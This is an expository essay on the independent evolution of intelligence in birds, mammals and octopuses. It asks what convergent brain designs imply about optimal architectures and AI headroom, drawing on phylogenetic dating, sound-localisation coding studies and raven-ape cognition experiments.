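# What the Separate Origins of Intelligence in Birds, Octopuses and Mammals Say About Optimal Brain Designs

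## Which animals are thought to have evolved intelligence independently?

Many biologists conclude that intelligence evolved more than once. The clearest cases are mammals, birds, and octopuses with their close relatives. Crows, parrots, apes, dolphins, elephants and octopuses can all solve some problems that are new to them, but the last common ancestor of crows and apes lived more than 300 million years ago. The last common ancestor they share with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had a far simpler nervous system than any of these animals. Within mammals and birds, several groups seem to have evolved greater intelligence independently.

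Each of these origins is a separate case of evolution producing an intelligent brain. If the brains have much the same design, that design may be close to the best available. If their designs differ, they may be just a few of many that would work, which also bears on how far artificial intelligence could surpass them.

### Convergence and homology

Convergent evolution occurs when lineages separately evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked. Flight is the standard example. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their last common ancestor did not, and neither did the last common ancestor of birds and bats, a lizard-like animal that lived on land.

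Homology is similarity that animals inherit from a common ancestor. The bones in bird and bat wings are homologous because both animals inherited an upper arm, a forearm and digits from the same four-limbed ancestor. Insect wings, which have no bones, do not share this homology. Birds and bats then evolved wings separately, with the bones supporting feathers in birds and a membrane of skin in bats. Their wings are therefore homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, and whether the resemblance counts as inherited depends on the level of comparison.

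Brains raise the same difficulty. All these animals have neurons, the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. Birds and mammals also both inherited a pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain. Since the 1960s, neuroanatomists have disputed how much else both groups inherited.

### The family tree and its dates

The earliest split on the tree separates the lines that led to humans and to octopuses. No one has found a fossil of their last common ancestor, so researchers date the split with molecular clocks. They count the differences between the DNA of living species and use fossils of known age to convert the count into years. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, fixed 46 branching points of the animal tree with the newest fossil evidence. They dated the origin of animals with a left and a right side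 to between 578 and 568 million years ago, and the human–octopus split to between 574 and 553 million years ago. By their central estimates, both lines had begun to branch by about 560 million years ago, so the split is probably older than that.

These dates are younger than those in many textbooks. An earlier clock analysis, *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals* (2015), dated the first two-sided animals to around 635 million years ago. Carlisle and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the fossils used to calibrate the clock, some of which geologists have since redated or reclassified. The ancestor's appearance is also an inference. Researchers picture it as small and worm-like mainly because the first undisputed signs of two-sided animals are tracks in sediment, whose makers could pass waves of muscle contraction along the body as an earthworm does. Researchers disagree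 about whether the ancestor already had a centralised nervous system. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) traces centralisation back to this ancestor, while Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Cephalopod Brains*, count more than five separate origins.

Mammals and birds parted much later. Across 30 molecular studies, the median date for their last common ancestor is 319 million years ago, with a spread from about 309 to 335 million. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too recent. It describes a sandstone block from a river bank in Victoria, Australia, that is between 359 and 354 million years old and carries the footprints of a clawed, five-toed animal. Claws are nearly universal in the group that contains mammals, reptiles and birds, and the known extinct relatives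 just outside that group lacked them. The prints look most like those of early reptiles. If a reptile made them, the line to mammals had already split off. One scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Newly Discovered Fossil Tracks May Rewrite Early History of Reptiles* said the find's importance depends on whether the team read the tracks correctly. On either date, birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years, so the choice of date matters little for comparing their brains.

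The clever birds arose during a burst of branching around the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Stiller, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity of avian evolution revealed by family-level genomes*, compared the genomes of 363 bird species and found that most of the main lineages of living birds separated at or just after the extinction, and that brain size relative to body size rose sharply afterward. Another genome comparison, *De Novo Whole-Genome Sequencing and Assembly of the Yellow-Throated Bunting*, dates the split between parrots and the songbirds' order, which includes crows, to about 65 million years ago.

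Parrots and crows evolved large brains by different routes. In a survey of fossil and living birds, *Bird Brain Evolution* (American Scientist, 2021) shows that parrots' bodies shrank quickly while their brains stayed relatively large. In corvids (the family of crows, ravens and jays), both body and brain grew, but the brain grew faster. Corvids make up only about 120 of some 5,000 songbird species, and most other songbirds have smaller brains for their size, so crows and parrots are unlikely to have simply kept a large brain from their common ancestor. But they inherited the same basic brain plan, which makes them a weaker case of independent evolution than birds and mammals.

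Primates, whales and elephants, all placental mammals, are also thought to have evolved intelligence independently of one another. *The Interrelationships of Placental Mammals and the Limits of Phylogenetic Inference* (2016) places elephants on one of the oldest branches and primates and whales together on another, and dates the ancestor of all placentals to between 86 and 100 million years ago. *On the origin of animals and placental mammals* (2026) reports a mean of about 80 million years from a later analysis, and defends a date before the end-Cretaceous extinction against critics who place the ancestor after it. The whale lineage split off about 55 million years ago. The earliest whales did not have especially large brains. Brain size increased in toothed whales (the group that includes dolphins) some 20 million years later, long after their line had separated from that of the primates.

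### Three brain plans

The mammalian brain plan centres on the neocortex, a sheet of neurons that typically has six layers and makes up most of the cerebral cortex. It processes sensory information from other parts of the brain and sends the results to the regions that direct behaviour. Human language and reasoning depend on it. Many neuroanatomists long believed that advanced cognition required such a sheet.

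The neocortex varies even among mammals. In *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (2007), Marino, Connor and colleagues point out that the neocortex of whales and dolphins is thinner and more folded than the human one and lacks the fourth layer. They suspect that signals enter it through very different wiring. They were replying to the neuroanatomist Paul Manger, who had argued that whale brains grew large because they filled with heat-producing support cells as the oceans cooled, and that neither the neurons nor the behaviour of whales gave evidence of complex cognition. Marino and colleagues answered that the bodies of toothed whales shrank during the cooling, although cold would be expected to favour larger ones. Their better evidence is that bottlenose dolphins in laboratories have learned abstract rules, followed instructions from trainers on a television screen, and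 imitated both sounds and movements on request. This answers Manger for bottlenose dolphins, but it is much weaker evidence about other species, which nobody has tested so closely.

Most neurons in a bird's pallium sit in clusters rather than in a six-layered sheet. The largest mass of them, the dorsal ventricular ridge, lies below the ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity in the forebrain. Early anatomists saw balls of cells without obvious landmarks and concluded that birds acted mostly on reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* quotes the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, who now holds that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. The comparison is loose, but it shows how much opinion has changed.

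The octopus brain has a different origin. Molluscs, which also include snails and clams, have ganglia, or knots of neurons, spread through the body. In the octopus, the ganglia have fused into more than 30 lobes packed around the oesophagus, so food passes through the middle of the brain. The topmost part, the vertical lobe, has over 25 million cells, about a twentieth of the animal's roughly 500 million neurons. Shigeno and colleagues treat it and a neighbouring lobe as the largest centre for learning and memory known in any invertebrate. *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives* notes that most of the octopus's neurons are in its arms, which feel and taste what they touch.

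An octopus has about half a billion neurons. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, that is about ten thousand times as many as most other molluscs have, and hundreds of times as many as a honeybee, which has about a million. The octopus's nearest relatives outside the cephalopods thus have tiny nervous systems. Unless all those other lineages lost large brains that their ancestors once had, the octopus line evolved its large brain independently.

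### What exactly has converged?

Flexible cognition means solving new problems by learning, planning or transferring rules. For example, an animal that has learned to choose the matching colour transfers the rule if it then chooses the matching shape without further training. Quanta Magazine describes ravens that plan ahead, crows that use tools, cockatoos that get into booby-trapped rubbish bins, and chickadees that keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. The chickadee's memory would not qualify as flexible cognition on its own because it serves only one purpose.

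Intelligence is harder to identify than to define. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) argues that comparative psychologists have no agreed test for it. A typical experiment shows that an animal's behaviour is consistent with, say, planning, and a sceptic then proposes a simpler mechanism that would produce the same behaviour. Some tests are also less selective than they once seemed. Mirror self-recognition was long thought to be limited to great apes, dolphins and elephants, but researchers later found that some fish use their reflections to guide their behaviour.

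Their larger objection is that the abilities researchers look for come from human psychology. People call crows "feathered apes," for example, treating apes as the standard. Barton and Barrett also doubt that thinking separates cleanly from sensing and moving. If it doesn't, a beak or a sucker-covered arm is part of how an animal thinks, and experimenters who try to cancel out its influence discard some of what they want to study. I think the published record probably overstates convergence, since experiments built around human skills have little chance of detecting a kind of intelligence that humans lack.

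Animals that evolved intelligence separately could have converged on the same architecture, learning algorithm or learned skill, and people who argue from convergence do not always say which they mean. An architecture is how neurons, or the units of an artificial network, are arranged and connected. A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a brain or machine changes those connections with experience. A learned skill is what the animal can do afterwards. For example, when a cockatoo has worked out how to open a bin, opening the bin is the skill. The rule that strengthened or weakened its connections as attempts succeeded or failed is the learning algorithm, and the clusters and pathways where those changes took place are the architecture.

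Animals can share a skill, a brain architecture or a learning algorithm without sharing the other two. Two animals may open the same box after learning in quite different ways, and two brains with different layouts may change their connections by the same rule. Researchers measure skills with behavioural experiments and study architecture through anatomy and genes. Learning algorithms are the hardest to observe, because researchers have to measure connections as they change. Yet knowing the algorithm is at least as important as knowing the skill for judging how much better a learning machine could be than a brain.

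### Two readings of the evidence

The separate origins may mean that intelligence has only a few robust designs near an optimum. Just as flight needs a surface that generates lift, thinking may need particular kinds of circuit, which any lineage under pressure to think ends up building. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that there are only limited degrees of freedom for making an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates. Fernando García-Moreno, who led one of the recent studies of bird and mammal brains, compared this to the pyramids of Egypt and South America, which separate peoples built because the shape is stable. Alternatively, many designs may be adequate, with evolution keeping whichever one a lineage reaches first. Tosches herself doubts that intelligence has an optimal design, and she calls the world outside the vertebrates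 "a wild west", with the octopus as her example. Bastienne Zaremba of Heidelberg University, who worked on an atlas of the bird pallium, found that birds and mammals build similar circuits out of different cell types, which is consistent with both interpretations.

The astrobiology paper *The Cosmic Zoo* (Bains and Schulze-Makuch, 2016) asks how likely life is to make each of its major innovations, and compares three models. In the "Critical Path" model, an innovation needs one particular set of preconditions and follows soon after they are in place, so lineages that reach it separately should use similar mechanisms. In the "Many Paths" model, many combinations of chance events can produce the same function, so the mechanisms should differ. In the "Random Walk" model, an innovation is so improbable that it should hardly ever happen twice. Vision that forms images has evolved at least ten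 times, which rules out the Random Walk for eyes, and several origins of intelligence would count against it for brains. The evidence on the other two models is mixed, because birds and mammals resemble each other more than either resembles the octopus. The models predict how often a function will evolve and by what means, but not how well it will work. A design that recurs because every lineage started from the same materials could still be mediocre.

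The two readings lead to different expectations about headroom, meaning how far a learning system could surpass the brain on a given measure, such as energy use or the amount of experience needed to learn a task.

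## When does convergence show that a design is near an optimum?

Separate lineages may have evolved similar brains because no design is much better, or because they started from similar materials. Telling these causes apart requires a few ideas from evolutionary theory.

### Peaks, limits and trade-offs

Biologists often picture evolution as movement across a fitness landscape. Each point in the landscape is a possible design, and its height is the number of surviving offspring an animal with that design would leave. Neighbouring points differ by one small change. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill until it reaches a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. A higher peak may exist elsewhere, but selection will not take the population there if the designs in between leave fewer offspring than the current one.

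Lineages also face limits on which designs they can reach, and a limit that all the compared lineages face is called a shared constraint. Some shared constraints come from physics, such as the energy needed to send a nerve signal. Others come from how embryos develop, which makes some variants common and others almost impossible.

Most designs have to do well on several measures at once. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. A thicker nerve fibre, for example, carries signals faster but takes up more room. O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann (2018), in *The Current State of Cephalopod Science*, point out that octopuses and their relatives evolved giant fibres to carry fast signals, while vertebrates wrap their fibres in myelin, a fatty insulation. A squid's giant fibre can be half a millimetre across or more, and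 an insulated fibre a few hundredths of a millimetre thick carries signals at least as fast. Measured by speed and thickness alone, the squid's fibre is far from the frontier, even if no small change would improve it. The gap may narrow if one also counts the resources needed to grow and feed the insulating cells, so whether a design is on the frontier depends on the measures one chooses.

### Four explanations of a resemblance

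One explanation for convergence is that the lineages reached a true optimum. Sharks, tunas, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all evolved streamlined bodies. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, asks what process other than natural selection could have produced that likeness. Drag slows a blunt body in water whatever its ancestry, and anyone who knows the physics can work out a good shape without studying animals.

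Species can also converge on a local optimum because it is easy to reach from similar starting points. Birds, bats and the extinct pterosaurs all turned their forelimbs into wings and so lost the use of their arms. Losos notes that no vertebrate has both wings and arms, although the combination could be very useful. All three lineages started with four limbs. Small changes could turn a limb into a wing, but apparently no series of small changes could add another pair. Their convergence therefore shows which local optimum was easiest to reach from four limbs, but not whether a better design was possible.

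Shared constraints can produce similarities that have no advantage. In salamanders, the number of toes depends partly on how many cells the embryo has in its limb bud. Many species that evolved smaller bodies or larger cells ended up with four toes instead of five, and losing the toe may have given them no advantage. Physical constraints can also make animals resemble machines. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes Rent's rule, a regularity in the wiring of computer chips that also fits brains. Under this rule, the number of connections C between a block of N units and the rest of the system follows C = kNᵖ, where k is the average number of links per unit and p lies between 0 and 1. Chips and brains share no ancestor, but both have to pack a lot of wiring into a small space.

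The remaining explanation for convergence is that the lineages inherited the same parts. Stickleback fish in separate glacial lakes have repeatedly lost their pelvic armour, and Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, trace this to the same gene, *Pitx1*, being switched off in the pelvic region in each population. The populations lost the armour independently, but they had inherited the same genetic switch.

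Chance can also produce convergence. Losos cites simulations in which lineages that changed at random, without selection, often grew more alike. A trait can also evolve as a by-product of another that selection favours, as when salamanders evolve smaller bodies by keeping juvenile features, including webbed feet. Biologists can guard against chance by checking whether the similarity appears mainly in species that live in similar conditions, though this does not rule out the four explanations above.

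How much engineers could improve on brains depends on why the brains converged. If brains are at a true optimum, an engineer can't do much better on the same measure, but if they are only at a local optimum, an engineer who starts from a different design might. A shared constraint limits machines only if machines face it too. Similarity that comes from inherited parts is almost no evidence about what else is possible.

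### A worked example

A feature shared by two lineages is weaker evidence that few brain designs work well if both inherited it from a common ancestor. For an invented example without inheritance, suppose a researcher finds a feature in one lineage, and a second lineage has a 0.9 probability of sharing it if few designs work well and 0.2 if many do. Finding the feature in the second lineage is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as probable if few designs work well, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio, as Bayes' rule requires, gives someone who began at even odds a probability of about 82% that few designs work well.

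Now suppose that inherited parts would have produced the likeness half the time anyway, whichever hypothesis is true. The probability of a match becomes

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if few designs work, and
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 if many do.

The ratio drops to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and even odds rise only to about 61%.

A third lineage that shares the feature adds much less evidence if the three may not be independent. If all three are fully independent, the ratio is 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. But if there is a one-in-two chance that all three owe the feature to the same ancestor, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.81)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04), or about 1.7, so the third lineage adds almost nothing.

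Inheritance does not weaken the evidence from differences between lineages. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the second lineage lacks the feature is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if few designs work and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 if many do. The ratio is eight to one in favour of many designs working, the same as it would be without any inheritance. A single lineage that solved the same problem differently can therefore outweigh several that solved it alike, provided it really faced the same problem.

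The example also assumes that the researcher picked the feature before looking for matches. Someone who compares twenty unrelated features will find at least one match about 99% of the time even if many designs work, since 1 − 0.8²⁰ is about 0.99. Losos raises a similar worry about genetics. Biologists often report that the same gene, *Mc1r*, is behind dark colouring in different animals, but this may partly reflect which genes they have studied and what journals publish.

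Even a very large ratio would support only the claim that few of the designs evolution can reach work well, not that those designs are near an optimum. To show that, researchers have to choose a task and a measure of success, calculate independently of the animals the best that any design could do under stated limits, and then measure how close real animals come. Convergence still helps, because one species might match the calculated optimum by luck, but several unrelated species are much less likely to.

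### Eyes

Camera eyes, which use a lens to focus an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells, are probably the best-known case of convergence. Powell and Mariscal list them in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods, the group that includes jellyfish, and even some single-celled organisms. The lens proteins differ from group to group, so lenses evidently evolved from whatever transparent material each lineage had.

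The usual objection is that these eyes are less independent than they look. The gene *Pax-6* starts eye development in animals as distantly related as flies and mice, and the ancestor of all bilaterally symmetrical animals probably already had both main types of light-sensitive cell. This is deep homology, in which separately evolved structures share inherited genes or cell types. Powell and Mariscal reply that the ancestor probably had no complex eye, and that *Pax-6* starts eye development without determining the features that make camera eyes alike. They treat eyes as one of the strongest cases of convergence, though not a conclusive one.

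Physics also sets a limit on vision that can be known without comparing animals. Light arrives in photons, and no detector can respond to less than one. Rhodopsin, the pigment in light-sensitive cells, can set off an electrical response to a single photon, so no pigment could detect a smaller amount of light. The whole eye does less well because many photons are lost in the fluid and tissue in front of the pigment or pass through the pigment without being absorbed. One part of a system can therefore be at its physical limit even when the system as a whole is not.

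The retina is the best-known part of the camera design that seems to fall short. In vertebrates, the light-sensitive cells sit at the back of the retina and point away from the light, which must first pass through layers of other neurons. The nerve fibres run across the front and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses, the light-sensitive cells face the light and the fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot. The difference arises in the embryo, where the vertebrate retina grows out of the brain and the octopus retina folds in from the skin.

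Some biologists defend the vertebrate arrangement because it puts the light-sensitive cells against a layer of tissue that feeds them and recycles their pigment, and because the overlying neurons are pushed aside in the spot of sharpest human vision. These benefits may well be real, but a retina facing the other way might have them too. Octopuses and vertebrates converged on a lens in front of a retina, where optics allows few alternatives, but not on the retina's wiring, where inherited patterns of embryonic development mattered more.

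Many insects and crustaceans instead have compound eyes, with a separate lens for each small patch of the view. A compound eye would have to be enormous to see as sharply as a camera eye. Compound eyes suit small animals, but they are plausibly a local optimum, because an insect lineage would probably have to pass through worse eyes to evolve a camera eye.

### Locating sounds

Hearing provides a better test for brains, because researchers calculated the best neural code and then compared it with recordings. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. Many neurons respond most strongly to one delay between the ears, and the brain uses their combined activity to judge direction. The researchers calculated which delays the neurons should prefer.

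In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that different neurons respond most strongly to different delays between the ears, within the range the animal's head can produce. Which neurons are active then indicates the sound's direction. Recordings from small mammals later suggested that there are instead two groups of neurons, both responding most strongly to delays longer than the head can produce. The animal would judge direction from the balance of activity between the two groups.

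The second arrangement makes sense because a neuron is most informative where its response changes fastest with delay. The response peaks at the neuron's preferred delay, where small shifts barely change it, and changes fastest on the slopes to either side. A 500-hertz tone repeats every 2,000 microseconds (millionths of a second), and a gerbil's head delays sound by at most about 120 microseconds, only 6% of a cycle. A neuron with a preferred delay of zero would therefore respond almost identically to the tone from every direction, while one with a much longer preferred delay has its steep slope within the gerbil's range. A macaque's head can delay sound by about 500 microseconds, and a 1,500-hertz tone repeats every 667 microseconds. Delays to the left and right together then cover more than a whole cycle, so it helps to spread the preferred delays evenly.

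Harper and McAlpine (2004), in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, applied this reasoning in a calculation. They adjusted the preferred delays of model neurons until the population encoded, as accurately as possible, the delays an animal naturally hears. The best code was two separate groups of preferred delays for small heads and low frequencies, and an even spread for large heads and high frequencies. This matched earlier findings in small mammals and in barn owls, which locate prey by high-frequency sound. For humans, the calculation favoured two groups below 400 hertz and an even spread above.

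Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, checked the calculation against recordings from five mammals. The calculation implied that below a certain frequency, which depends on head size, most neurons should prefer delays longer than the head can produce. This was true in all five species, whereas Jeffress's model would predict the opposite.

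| Species | Longest delay the head produces (microseconds) | Frequency below which the test applied (hertz) | Preferred delays longer than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 | 48 of 56 (86%) |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 | 69 of 94 (73%) |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 209 | 51 of 78 (65%) |

The calculation also predicted a pattern that neither older model does. At intermediate frequencies, a single group of neurons should prefer delays near zero, and at slightly higher frequencies there should be two groups, both preferring delays within the head's natural range. Harper and colleagues found this pattern in guinea pigs, cats and macaques. In macaques, the only species with enough high-frequency data, preferred delays were also spread roughly evenly above about 1,000 hertz, as predicted.

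The evidence is weaker at intermediate frequencies than at low ones. The result for cats comes from 14 neurons in one frequency band. The neurons' measured preferences were also more scattered than the calculated ones, and the patterns changed at lower frequencies than expected in guinea pigs and macaques but at higher ones in cats. Harper and colleagues suggest that cats, as predators, may concentrate on sounds straight ahead. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the mismatch, so it needs a separate test.

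Two other studies support parts of the picture. *The Opponent Channel Population Code of Sound Location Is an Efficient Representation* also arrives at the mammals' two broad groups, but starts from natural sounds rather than from accuracy on pure tones. Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019), in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*, found that people hear soft sounds as closer to straight ahead than loud ones. This error is expected if the brain compares two overall levels of activity, but not if it reads direction off a map. The result fits the calculation easily at low frequencies and less easily above 400 hertz.

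Lesica, Lingner and Grothe (2010) note in *Population Coding of Interaural Time Differences in Gerbils and Barn Owls* that ears with eardrums, and with them the ability to use these delays, evolved separately in birds and mammals. They recorded from 112 neurons in gerbils, took another team's earlier recordings of 58 neurons in barn owls, and had a computer program infer the direction of a sound from the activity. In gerbils, the program did just as well when it simply added up the activity of all the neurons. In owls, adding everything up lost the information, and each extra neuron made the answer worse, so the two animals clearly use different codes.

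The gerbils and the owls could both be close to the best design for their own circumstances. The gerbils had to locate sounds below about 1,200 hertz, the owls heard sounds above 2,000, and the calculation gives a different best code for each. If both are close to their best design, the difference between them would not show that many designs are adequate, and the eight-to-one ratio in the worked example would not apply to them.

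The theory does not fully account for the owl, however. The calculation implies that owls should switch to two groups at low frequencies, but Lesica and colleagues cite recordings which suggest that they keep the map-like code there. Perhaps using one code at all frequencies is simpler for an owl, a benefit that the calculation leaves out. Or perhaps the owl's ancestors evolved the map-like code and no small change leads away from it. The recordings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

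### Contingency and convergence

Biologists were arguing about what repeated evolution proves long before these recordings. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if one could rewind "the tape of life" and play it again, the result would be radically different. He thought that luck largely determined which animals survived the extinctions of the Cambrian period, over 485 million years ago, and that everything later depended on the survivors. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied many of the same fossils, replied that evolution keeps arriving at the same solutions. He compiled catalogues of examples, including the more than 70 times that insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants.

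Powell and Mariscal think that much of this evidence misses Gould's point. Gould accepted that physics shapes animals in broad ways, so streamlined swimmers would not have surprised him. He also expected related animals to evolve many of the same features, because they inherit the same ways of building a body. Animals can imitate ants only where ants exist, so if ants are an accident, 70 imitations of them are weak evidence of what would happen if evolution were replayed.

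They call this kind of case "Gouldian repetition", where selection keeps acting on inherited development that could easily have been different. To separate it from true convergence, they ask how specific the likeness is, how independent its developmental causes are, and how common the conditions it depends on are. Camera eyes do well on all three, since light is everywhere and the structures are detailed. Red, trumpet-shaped flowers adapted to hummingbirds do badly, although they have evolved nearly 20 times, because they depend on hummingbirds and occur only among fairly close relatives. The more distantly two lineages are related, the more independent their development is likely to be, but both can keep genes like *Pax-6* for hundreds of millions of years. *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution* (2012) argues that there is no sharp line between repetition and true convergence, only degrees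 of shared development.

Powell and Mariscal acknowledge that lineages in similar conditions fail to converge far more often than they converge. Their tests help to show whether a design would evolve again, but not how well it works or whether it is near an optimum.

The philosopher Adrian Currie is more optimistic about using one lineage to learn about another. In *Convergence as Evidence*, Currie (2013) argues that convergences are central to confirming claims about adaptation. If a trait goes with a certain environment in one lineage, that is some reason to think it serves the same purpose in another. In *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation*, Currie (2021) recognizes the main difficulty, which is that this inference often fails because the effect of selection depends so heavily on a lineage's history. He suggests comparing close relatives or combining the comparison with other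 evidence. Comparing close relatives makes it safer to infer what a trait is for but harder to establish an optimum, because close relatives share the most inherited parts.

In the 1990s, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a stricter test that does not require convergence. A researcher builds a model in which only natural selection affects the trait, derives a number from it, and compares that number with measurements. If they agree within the error of measurement, the trait is probably at a local optimum. If not, something other than selection matters, or the model is wrong. The test's weakness is that a researcher can always make the model fit by adding an assumption, as with the cats that listen straight ahead. By this standard, the mammals' code for direction matches the model in outline but not in the exact numbers.

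Losos suggests a more direct check by creating the alternatives. Breeders and geneticists can sometimes produce variants that do not occur in nature and measure whether they do worse. Researchers cannot breed a crow with a six-layered cortex, but they can simulate different circuits on a computer and compare them on the same task.

### What evidence about brains has to show

Evidence from brains has to pass several tests before it supports the claim that they are near an optimum.

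1. The researcher names the feature precisely and in advance, and says whether it is a skill, an architecture or a learning algorithm. "A large brain" is so vague that almost any clever animal will have one.
2. The last common ancestor lacked the feature, and the parts that both lineages inherited do not dictate it. Birds and mammals both built on an inherited pallium, so the genetic evidence matters much more for them than for the octopus.
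3. Structures that look alike do the same work. Webbed feet help some salamanders cling to wet surfaces and do nothing for others, while fish with very different jaws can produce the same suction. Layers in two brains might likewise do different things, and a cluster of neurons might do the same job as a sheet.
4. Someone has calculated the best possible performance from limits that were not read off the animals, and measured brains come close to it. Researchers have made such calculations for the wiring of some learning circuits.
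5. The calculation includes designs very different from those that evolved. Any local optimum will beat its neighbours.
6. The count includes lineages that faced the same problem and solved it another way, or never solved it.
7. The limits in the calculation also apply to machines. A brain has to fit inside a body, grow from a single cell and run on what the animal can eat, and a data centre does not.

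## How do crows, parrots and octopuses compare with apes in experiments?

Ravens score about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on many of the tests that all three have taken. Parrots do as well on some tests and much worse on others. Octopuses and cuttlefish have taken few of the same tests as apes. Researchers disagree about how much ability the scores reflect, partly because an animal can often pass a test in more than one way and some tests are so easy that they don't distinguish between the species that pass them.

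### Ravens on a test battery for primates

In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of short tasks for comparing apes with human children. They gave it to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden food, but the children did much better on social ones, such as using a pointing hand as a clue.

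Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for eight young ravens, giving them nine physical tasks and six social ones. In most tasks the experimenter hid food under one of two or three cups, and the raven chose by pecking a cup or pointing its beak through the wire mesh. In one task the experimenter shook only the empty cup, so the bird had to work out from the silence that the food was in the other. In another, the experimenter swapped the cups around while the bird watched. The two experimenters had raised the ravens by hand. They repeated the battery when the birds were four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, though one raven stopped cooperating during the second round.

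The ravens did best at choosing the larger of two amounts of food and worst on the spatial tasks. They scored as well at four months as at sixteen. Their scores were close to the apes' on quantities and on reading the experimenter's intentions, slightly lower on causal reasoning and communication, and clearly lower on the spatial tasks. In Pika and colleagues' statistical model, a chimpanzee's odds of a correct choice on a spatial task were about 4.5 times a raven's, and an orangutan's about 2.5 times.

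Outside the spatial tasks, the claim that ravens match apes rests on finding no clear difference, and a sample of eight ravens can easily miss a moderate difference. On causal reasoning, for example, the model's 95% range for the chimpanzees' odds of success is 0.9 to 2.5 times the ravens', so the data fit both equal ability and a sizeable advantage for chimpanzees.

The ravens' poor spatial scores are odd because ravens hide food and steal from each other's stores. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have treated the experimenter as a rival for the food. But they think this could have lowered the scores on every physical task, so it does not explain why the spatial scores were the lowest.

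The battery also distinguishes monkeys from apes less well than one might expect. When other researchers gave it to long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, both species scored much like the apes, and chimpanzees did better than the macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use. A raven that matches chimpanzees on the rest of the battery therefore also matches macaques.

According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have now given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four parrot species (African greys and three macaws). The parrots scored at chance on all six groups of tasks. Few researchers believe that parrots are so much less capable than ravens, because parrots do well on many other tests. The parrots worked with ten familiar people who had not raised them and four assistants they did not know. Pika and colleagues suspect that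 this affected the scores, and add that the same test may not be equivalent for different species.

### Planning for a future need

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test of foresight based on a children's story. A girl dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon, and the next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes the "spoon test" if it uses a past experience to prepare for a future need in a different setting (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026, *Time in mind*).

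Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave a version of this test to orangutans and bonobos in 2006. They trained the apes to get food by putting a tube into an apparatus or by reaching for a bottle with a hook. Then they blocked access to the apparatus and let each ape choose among useful and useless objects before it left the room. When the ape came back an hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment, it could use the tool if it had chosen correctly.

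In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested five ravens in a similar way. The birds learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. Later they chose among four objects, only one of them useful, and had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. They chose the useful object far more often than expected by chance, and still succeeded on roughly nine trials in ten after the 17-hour wait. In other trials they usually chose the stone or cap over a small piece of food. Wild ravens do not trade with people or habitually use tools, so Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens have a general ability to plan.

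Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the ravens had already learned which objects led to food. A raven might pick the bottle cap because the cap had become attractive, without thinking about the future.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this objection into a simulation. The simulated animal learns two kinds of value. The first, *v*, is the value of an action in a given situation, such as taking a bottle cap on seeing one. The second, *w*, is the value of the situation itself. Whenever an action leads to a new situation, both values move part of the way toward the value of that new situation:

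- Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)
- Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here α is the learning rate, *u*′ is the inborn value of the new situation (high for food, zero for a person holding out a hand), and *w*′ is its learned value. Because *w*′ is included, value spreads backward from the food to the person who gives it and then to the cap. The same effect lets animal trainers get a rabbit to work for the sound of a clicker. The animal chooses each action with a probability proportional to e*ᵛ*, so it usually, but not always, chooses the action with the highest value.

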